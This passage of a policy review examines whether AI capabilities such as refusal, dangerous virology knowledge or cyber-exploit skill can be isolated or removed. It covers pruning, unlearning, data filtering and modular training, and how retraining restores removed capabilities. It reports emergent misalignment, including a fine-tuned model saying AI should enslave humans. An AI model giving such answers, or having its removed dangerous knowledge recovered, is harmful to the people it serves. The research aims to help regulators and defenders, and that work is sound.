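Pruning one ability sometimes affected the others more than their overlap suggested, so overlap is not a reliable measure of entanglement. Pruning harmful writing had relatively little effect, since the models could still detect harm and explain it fairly well once the researchers got past their refusals. But removing refusal from the 14-billion-weight Qwen model lowered the quality of its explanations from 5.0 to 3.7 on a five-point scale with one method, and to 2.4 with a cruder one. After the cruder change, the model said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

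Removing the weights for explanation from the same model raised its harmfulness under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers could not remove detection from the Llama model without also ruining its general knowledge and ability to write coherently.

These side effects are possible because each list contains only the highest-ranked weights, and weights work in sequence. A weight that matters for explaining harm can pass its result to the weights that produce refusals without being among the top weights for refusal. The lists are also far from complete mechanisms, since the model stopped working when the researchers kept only the weights on a list and set the rest to zero.

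An auditor should therefore not accept a low overlap as proof that a company can safely change one capability. Test scores from before and after the change are better evidence, but only if the tests cover the abilities the change might damage. Orgad and colleagues found the worst side effect outside the standard benchmarks. After they pruned harmful writing from the Llama model, it refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often began with an apology. The researchers had chosen finance because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. A company that changes one capability should likewise first test the lawful subjects closest to it.

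They also looked for where in the network each ability sits. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, and pruning within five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. The weights for harmful writing were spread much more widely, and pruning within any quarter of the layers had less effect than pruning across all of them.

### Tracing behaviour to individual neurons

Research on individual neurons, the simple processing units in a network, is slightly more encouraging. Neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

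Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this extra step may not be necessary. When they traced which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, the neurons gave as compact a description as the autoencoders did.

If engineers can trace a behaviour to a small number of neurons, they can better predict what will happen when they disable one. But each neuron does only a small part of what a capability requires. Even if a neuron responded only to viral proteins, a model could use it both to explain a vaccine and to help someone make a virus more dangerous. Tracing could therefore help an auditor see which parts two functions share, but it would not separate the functions.

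### Training on one narrow task

Companies usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, and the effects can spread too. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had a legitimate reason to ask for insecure code, such as a computer security class. In 2026 the same group reported in *Nature* that the rate reached 50% in some cases.

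In later experiments on other subjects, Orgad and colleagues used three existing datasets of 6,000 examples, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from one dataset, then asked them eight open-ended questions and counted only answers that were coherent, misaligned and outside the training subject. One Qwen model trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him.

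The researchers used the other 1,000 examples to find the weights responsible, and pruned these from the original model before fine-tuning it. This reduced emergent misalignment in every condition, although the models learned the bad medical advice just as well as without pruning. Pruning weights found with one subject often reduced misalignment from training on another. The effects of narrow training therefore seem to spread partly through a small set of shared weights, and engineers can partly block that spread.

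Blocking a capability sometimes weakened an unrelated one. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning based on the extreme-sports examples significantly reduced coding ability, which few people checking a change to sports advice would have thought to test.

These experiments show that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others with no obvious connection to it. A company that fine-tunes a model to comply with a duty on one function should therefore test its other functions too. The experiments used deliberately harmful examples, so they are not evidence that training a chatbot to search more often would make it malicious.

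### Whether cyber skill comes with coding skill

Training for one capability can also improve another, so a company may produce a regulated capability without aiming for it. The most prominent case is skill at cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to a limited group of partners because the model was so good at attacking software.

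*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), compares Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6. The researchers asked both models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is plausible, because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw first has to understand what it allows an attacker to do.

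AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts this explanation in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026). Millidge suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and reinforces the successful ones. Cyberattacks suit this method because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Millidge also notes that the model improved far more in cybersecurity than in most other areas, whereas general progress usually raises many scores modestly.

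Millidge calls this highly speculative and has no inside information, so Anthropic's account deserves more weight. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because "not explicitly trained" could still allow extensive practice at finding and repairing bugs, which would teach much of the same skill. Scores from other companies' models don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That could mean that any strong general model acquires the skill, or that both companies trained for it.

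Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives clearer evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks, but that it was better at them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that in one set of tests Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of cases and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in 80%. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

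Finding flaws therefore seems to come with general coding ability, while exploiting them seems to require something more, possibly the targeted training that Millidge suspects. A difference in overall ability is a less convincing explanation, because Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it created the gap deliberately by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. This suggests that such training matters, but it does not show how Mythos 5 was trained.

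Anthropic has also tried to hold back a model's cyber skill while improving its other capabilities. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber skill. This is promising, but it is a single case, and nobody outside the company can tell how much those efforts contributed to the result.

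### What a drafter can infer

A rule about the web search tool itself does not depend on separating anything inside the model. A rule that requires better search answers is harder to apply to search alone, because those answers depend on the model's skill at deciding when to search and at summarising pages. None of these experiments isolated either skill, and summarising is such a general skill that it may be at least as hard to separate as factual knowledge. The drafter can still set a standard for search answers, but should expect the company to improve the whole model to meet it, and should require tests of the model's other functions before and after the change.

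The failed attempt to remove factual knowledge is the closest evidence here, and it counts against a rule that a model must not contain virology knowledge. It isn't decisive, because TriviaQA covers general knowledge and a narrow subject might separate more cleanly. A rule that a model must not give certain answers looks more achievable, since Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful writing while leaving much of the underlying knowledge in place. That knowledge is still a risk, because fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' ability to write such answers. It is therefore important to decide whether the rule should protect only against ordinary users or also against people who can retrain the model. Removing the knowledge after training and keeping it out during training would require different methods. With any method, the drafter should require tests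 on lawful neighbouring subjects such as vaccines, where refusals like those seen with financial advice would do real harm.

A rule that applies only when a company trains a model for cyberattacks would miss models that gain this skill by getting better at coding. The rule should depend on what a new model can do in tests, whatever its developer intended. It should also distinguish finding flaws from writing working exploits. Finding flaws is hard to separate from ordinary programming, and defenders need it to repair their software. Writing exploits is a better target because it is closer to the harm and Opus 5 was much weaker at it than at finding flaws. That gap may not last, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests with each new model.

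## Removing a capability after training

If tests show that a finished model contains too much information about dangerous viruses, a regulator could order its developer to remove that information. Refusal training and filters leave it in the weights, and they offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can download the published weights and retrain them.

The most literal way to remove a capability is to train a new model without the material it was learned from, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that alters the trained model to remove chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. Much of the early research was about privacy, because EU data protection law lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that "unlearning" now covers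 two different aims: removing the effect of particular training data from the weights, and suppressing particular content in the model's output. A company could suppress the content and report that it had removed the data's effect.

### How one method works

The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge is RMU ("representation misdirection for unlearning"). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of it. The developer first collects two sets of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers on the topics to be removed. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, and for this they used Wikipedia articles.

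RMU then changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. It picks one layer and trains the model to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = F + αR

F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

- h(t) is the list of activations for a token t, which is a word or part of a word.
- h₀(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
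- u is a fixed direction, and c sets how far along it the activations should go.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.
- α sets how much preserving the retain set counts compared with disrupting the forget set.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they are (3, 12) for a word in a virology paper and the target c·u is (6, 8), that word adds 3² + 4² = 25 to F. Training pushes the activations towards (6, 8) for every word in every such paper, so the later layers can no longer distinguish one dangerous topic from another. R starts at zero and grows if the activations for ordinary text change, so keeping R low helps limit damage to the model's other capabilities.

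Li and colleagues originally calculated the direction u by comparing the model's activations under a prompt that called it a novice and one that called it an expert. The later version, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, uses a random direction instead. Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, so whatever the other layers had stored about viruses remained.

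### Scoring the result

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure dangerous knowledge in AI models. Its first version had 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous information without revealing it. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, so the public test seems to be a reasonable proxy.

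A model called Zephyr-7B answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 29.3% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak on a larger model. It extracted answers from the original in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that unlearning did more than hide the knowledge.

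A low score can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so 65.5% implies that Zephyr knew 54% of the answers, and 29.3% implies that it knew 6%. But the formula assumes that the model always gives the answers it knows. A model that knows every answer and picks a letter at random will also score 25%.

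*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model was running. The method did not change any weights, so all the knowledge must still have been in the model.

For some tests, the right target is above 25%, the score expected from guessing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, which found that 20 tested nothing dangerous. A model that scored 58% at the start and lost only the dangerous knowledge would still get about 58% of those 20 right, and so about 30% overall. A score of 25% would suggest that it had lost or hidden some harmless knowledge too.

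### Retraining as a test

A better way to tell whether a capability is gone or only hidden is to retrain the model a little and check whether the capability returns. To avoid reteaching the model the answers it would be tested on, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model does well on the rest, it must have kept those facts through the unlearning, since the retraining could not have taught them.

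For knowledge from pre-training, retraining restored at least 88% of the models' original accuracy with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because a model that started at 65% accuracy and lost all the knowledge would still keep 38% of that accuracy by guessing. Even so, 88% means that most of the knowledge was still there. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that it ruined the model's performance on the material it was supposed to keep, retraining brought back much of the knowledge they had tried to remove.

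The test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on some tasks teaches the model to do others. A model can also pass if the unlearning hid each fact in a different way. The result also depends on which facts are used. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods did much better on the test. A company could therefore make its method look more effective than it is by demonstrating it on facts recently added to the model.

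A removed capability can also be recovered with very little fine-tuning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Zephyr whose biology score fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on ten examples that did not contain the dangerous material raised the score to 61.6%. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

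They did the same with a version of Zephyr with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, and its score rose from 27.9% back to 57.0%. By this measure, unlearning was no harder to undo than refusal training. Part of the reason may be that RMU mainly adds noise when the model detects a dangerous topic. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from this noise rather than from a loss of knowledge.

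Later work mostly agrees. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on biological knowledge and found that none prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough training settings. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also reports that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge.

### Better results in 2026

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions, and retraining on almost any related text changes them back. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining undoes is roughly

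1 − e^(−*a*σ²*T*)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *a* is a constant. If *a*σ²*T* is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3%.

They therefore designed a method that concentrates on the minor directions and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a version of Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table compares their best combination with RMU. The last column gives the MMLU score before and after unlearning.

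| Experiment | Score before | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology (Łucki and colleagues) | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| RMU, biology (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 65.1% → 45.5% |
| New combination, biology (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 65.1% → 64.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 65.1% → 52.8% |
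| New combination, cybersecurity (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 65.1% → 64.7% |

This is a large improvement, and the knowledge stayed suppressed even though the retraining used four fifths of the forbidden facts. But adding the new idea to plain RMU only lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. The big gains came from combining it with two earlier techniques, which had already lowered the score to 37.2% without it. Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits in two other models of about the same size. They focused on retraining and acknowledge that jailbreaks might need further defences.

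*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports progress. After retraining on 60 examples, a model with standard unlearning got 63% of the WMDP biology questions right, while one with the paper's added protection got 36%.

The results for skills are worse. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove the ability to program in Perl from a model with 8 billion weights, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They tested whether the model's Perl programs worked when run, and also checked its skill in Python and Bash. When they edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps. That made it hard to stop at the right moment, and several runs damaged the model's Bash skill before removing enough of its Perl skill. Editing a single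 layer caused less damage and met the limits on side effects in all five runs. But in all five, retraining the model on eight examples restored at least half of what it had lost.

Proud and Fram also found that the wording of a test could change its result. In one experiment on geography, unlearning made models much worse at picking the right answer to complete a sentence. When the researchers instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the models' responses still ranked the right answer first every time.

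They did not test Xiao and colleagues' method, so the two papers don't contradict each other. That method might also work on skills. But the best results so far are for multiple-choice questions about facts, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks or weapons would care at least as much about what a model can do as about what it knows.

### What else the model loses

After unlearning, Li and colleagues' model kept most of its college-level biology knowledge, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage.

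An average score can easily hide such losses. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a model that fell from 50% to 25% in one of them would lose less than half a point overall. The 0.4-point fall in Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment could in principle reflect the loss of most of the model's ability in one subject, though they used retain text from related fields, which should make this less likely.

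Unlearning could also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to notice and avoid them in its own code. It might also be worse at recognising dangerous requests. Better methods may reduce these side effects. But when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

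Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. Those experts would keep the capability, but students and anyone else without approval would lose it.

### Working it out or looking it up

Even perfect removal may leave a model able to produce the forbidden answer. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model from which knowledge of tigers has been removed. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra. If a user explains that a certain animal is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" too, which would make the model worse at recognising zebras.

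Unlearning may remove the facts about one weapon from a model but leave enough general chemistry for the model to work them out once a user describes what the weapon does. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need filters on a model's inputs and outputs, however good unlearning becomes. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him, because models generalise beyond their training data.

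This objection is weaker when the user has to explain most of a weapon to the model, because that user already knows most of it. The tiger example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much help a real model could give. The objection is stronger for a chatbot with web search, which can look up the missing facts itself, so the regulator would have to cover the search tool too.

### Raising the cost

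Unlearning can still be worth doing if it makes misuse harder. Proud and Fram argue that nobody can make it impossible to recover a removed capability, because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery as hard as possible without losing useful skills. By that standard, unlearning achieves a good deal if it holds up against retraining on most of the forbidden material, but very little if an attacker can undo it with ten examples.

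How much it helps to make a capability harder to restore also depends on who has the weights. If the company keeps them, most users cannot retrain the model at all, and even concealed knowledge is harder for them to reach. The company may sell fine-tuning as a service, but it can check what customers use it for. With an open-weight model, only one person has to restore the capability. That person can publish the restored version, and everyone else can download it for free.

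Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot be the only basis for claiming that an open-weight release is safe. Roland and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi in *DETER* (2026), report that methods that act during training look more durable.

### What a duty to remove could require

A law could require a company to train a new model without particular documents, but it could not require the company to remove "knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous" in the same literal sense. As Bogen and colleagues explain, a model is not a database from which a company can delete an entry. Barez and colleagues note a related mismatch in privacy law, which treats deletion as either done or not done, while deletion from a trained model is a matter of degree.

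An honest duty would therefore set a measurable result. Proud and Fram's definition of success is a good starting point because it combines a limit on the dangerous capability with a limit on the damage to everything else. Adapted for a law on virology, it might require a developer to show that:

- the model scores no higher than a set level on a test of dangerous virology, however the questions are worded;
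- it stays below that level after independent testers have spent a set amount of effort trying to restore the knowledge;
- its scores in named neighbouring subjects, such as vaccine research, have not fallen by more than a set amount.

The testers would need the exact version that the public will get. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits before release, and this can erase small changes. In two of Proud and Fram's experiments, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller after rounding. A company could pass the test with one version and unknowingly release another in which much of the dangerous knowledge was accessible again.

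The regulator would also have to choose how much effort the testers should make. For a model that stays on the company's servers, that level could be what a customer might manage through the fine-tuning service. For an open-weight model, it should be closer to what a well-funded group could afford, and testing has to happen before release because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

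## Building the separation in during training

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty of removing a subject from a trained model if they decide before training which subjects to keep separate. They can leave a subject out of the training data, or have the model learn it in a part of the network that engineers can later switch off.

### Leaving a subject out

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text.

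The filtering software first searched each document for terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". It kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, and these documents made up over 91% of the main training data. A classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous, could then check the rest. The procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

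The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training data. Many of these documents were probably harmless. Another version deleted only documents that the classifier rated more likely dangerous than not, which came to 0.94%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions from the WMDP benchmark, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The strictest filter lowered the score from 43% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version of the test, where the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others, the score fell from 36% to 24%, about chance. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, and a gentler filter avoided nearly all of that loss.

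The filtered models were also much harder to retrain. They withstood 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of dangerous biology text, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. By contrast, ten unrelated examples had been enough to undo RMU. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands, so the main obstacle may be finding enough good text to train on.

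Despite the missing knowledge, the filtered models answered questions about a relevant research paper well when given its summary. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a chatbot that looks up such papers adds little danger, since a person could use the same search tool. This argument may underrate the help a model gives by explaining and combining what it finds. A safeguard that scrambles the models' processing of dangerous topics stopped them from using the summaries, but no defence the researchers tested held when they both retrained the models and gave them the summaries.

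Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive without any particular document. If so, a developer could not use filtering to meet a duty to make a chatbot less flattering or less likely to encourage emotional dependency.

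### The cost of several versions

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers but not to the public has to train two models, because each combination of capabilities needs its own training run. Each subject that can be included or left out doubles the number of possible combinations, so four subjects give 16.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, training even two versions of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. The company would also have to run each version on its own hardware, including versions that few customers use.

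O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for models that stay on a company's servers. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but for trusted users it could also search a restricted library of scientific papers. This relies on the model's ability to use text it is given, which also weakens filtering as a safeguard. The arrangement would probably work better for questions that a few papers can answer than for research that draws on a whole field.

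### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get many versions from one training run. In the standard design for language models, each layer contains a large block of neurons that processes every token. GRAM keeps this block as part of a general-purpose core and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

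h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

- h_in is the list of numbers that enters the block, and h_out is the list that leaves it.
- E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules.
- Each m is a switch, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The core's switch, m₁, is always 1.

If E₂ is the virology module, a vaccine laboratory would get a model that computes E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in), and the public would get one that computes only E₁(h_in). Deleting a module has the same effect as setting its switch to 0 in every layer.

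This is useful only if the model's knowledge of virology is in the virology module. Ordinary training adjusts every weight that helps to process a text, so the core would learn virology too. GRAM prevents much of this by controlling which weights are updated after each batch, the group of texts the model processes between updates. The table gives the settings for the main experiment.

| Text in the batch | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
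|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Every part that processed it |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core 50% of the time |

The method is the same for the other sensitive subjects as for virology. Switching on random modules for general text trains the core to work with or without them. Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns virology, but in this experiment they were frozen only half the time, so some virology knowledge could still reach the core.

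### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues measure a capability by how well the model predicts text on the subject. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, using a figure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps the baseline needs to reach the model's loss ÷ training steps the baseline needs to reach its own final loss

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology papers is 2.14 after 5,000 steps and 2.00 after 10,000, when its training ends. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 2.14, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5, meaning it predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Its loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's final loss, because improvement slows as training goes on. The ratio makes it easier to compare results across subjects and model sizes, but it does not show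 whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

The ideal ratio for a removed capability is 0, but even a model with no training on a subject scores well above that. Roland and colleagues showed this with two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics their own modules. With only the module for alien encounters on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A filtered model, trained without any stories labelled with that topic, scored 0.65. It could still predict much of the text because it had learned English and storytelling from the other stories.

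GRAM averaged 0.77 over all the removed topics and filtering averaged 0.78, but scores varied widely by topic. Roland and colleagues report that the model trained without any of the four topics scored 0.64 on deadlines and 0.90 on bygone eras. The score on bygone eras is presumably higher because many stories with other labels are also set in the past.

The models' stories also show what the modules do. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. In GRAM's continuation, he finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, but sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. The story still made sense without the module, but the model replaced the missing topic with a familiar one.

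The more often the core learns from sensitive text, the less separate the subjects are. On the stories, when the core never learned from the four topics, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained ones. When it always learned from them, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. A developer therefore has to give up some quality on the subjects it keeps to remove the others more cleanly.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

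The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

The table gives compute ratios averaged over five versions, one with no sensitive subject and four with one sensitive subject each. "Filtering plus adapters" means training a filtered model, freezing it, and then training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. "Unlearning" is a method called MaxEnt, which makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible.

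| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM and adapters both performed almost as well as filtering with a fifth of the training compute. Adapters are already a common technique, so a developer could get most of this benefit without GRAM. Unlearning looked best at first, but no longer did after the researchers retrained the models.

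The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The general data contained no Lisp files but plenty of other code and papers, from which the model probably learned much of what it needed for cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues do not give a figure for virology with its module off, but the averages imply about 0.7.

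Much of any paper is ordinary English, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that the model kept 76% of its knowledge of cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues looked at a few sentences word by word and found that switching off a module mainly affected specialist terms, such as "fission" and "scission" in nuclear physics. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The retraining test was small, with 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents an attacker with limited means, and that a stronger attacker should be able to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

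They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared versions that kept only virology. GRAM's average score on the three removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering gave almost the same results. After retraining, the smallest GRAM model scored 1.09, a complete recovery, while the largest scored only 0.45.

This looks very encouraging for larger models, but part of the improvement after retraining comes from the design of the test. The amount of retraining text stayed the same while the training data grew, so it equalled about 22% of the original text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker could use more text for a bigger model. Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

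Two further experiments favoured GRAM over adapters. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules, a combination GRAM had not been trained on, it scored about 0.95 on each of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Its score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, so a customer with access to everything would get a slightly weaker general model. With all four adapters on, that score fell further, to 0.76.

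In the other experiment, half the training data had no subject labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the core learned sensitive subjects from it, and both methods scored 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM let every part learn from unlabelled text and scored 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it picks up most of what the model learns from similar text, even without a label. But they removed labels at random, whereas real mistakes would follow a pattern, for example if a filter regularly missed dangerous passages in general medical textbooks.

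### Other ways to keep capabilities apart

GRAM builds on earlier work at Anthropic and elsewhere. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia so that they could remove its knowledge of biology. They measured the damage to its general knowledge separately from the damage to its knowledge of subjects close to biology, where a regulator should expect most of it. Their method did less damage for the same amount of removal than earlier versions of the technique. A model fully trained with one of those versions performed only about as well as a lightly filtered model did after 20% of its training.

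The most relevant experiment for a duty on web search separates skills instead of subjects. In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen model with 32 billion weights three adapters, one each for planning research, searching for evidence and writing the answer. The model switches between adapters with a tool call. It averaged 45.5% on eight research tests, compared with 42.8% for a version with all its weights changed by training.

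Engineers can retrain the search adapter without changing the writing adapter. This is useful because, in one test, training one skill after another in shared weights erased about half of the gains in writing. But a duty to give accurate search answers would still involve both adapters, because the writing adapter composes the text that the user reads. Deleting the search adapter would not fully remove the ability to search, because the frozen model could already search to some extent without it.

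Shi and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counts as search. When they tried to separate finding evidence from checking it, small changes to their labelling rules moved the same step from one category to the other, so they kept both in one adapter. A legislator who defined search too finely could run into the same problem.

Engineers may also be able to add a capability without any training. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write new neurons directly into two small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The additions let the models multiply 20-digit numbers and solve several kinds of logic puzzle. Each addition has a gate designed to stay at exactly zero unless the prompt matches the task, so the rest of the model should work as before.

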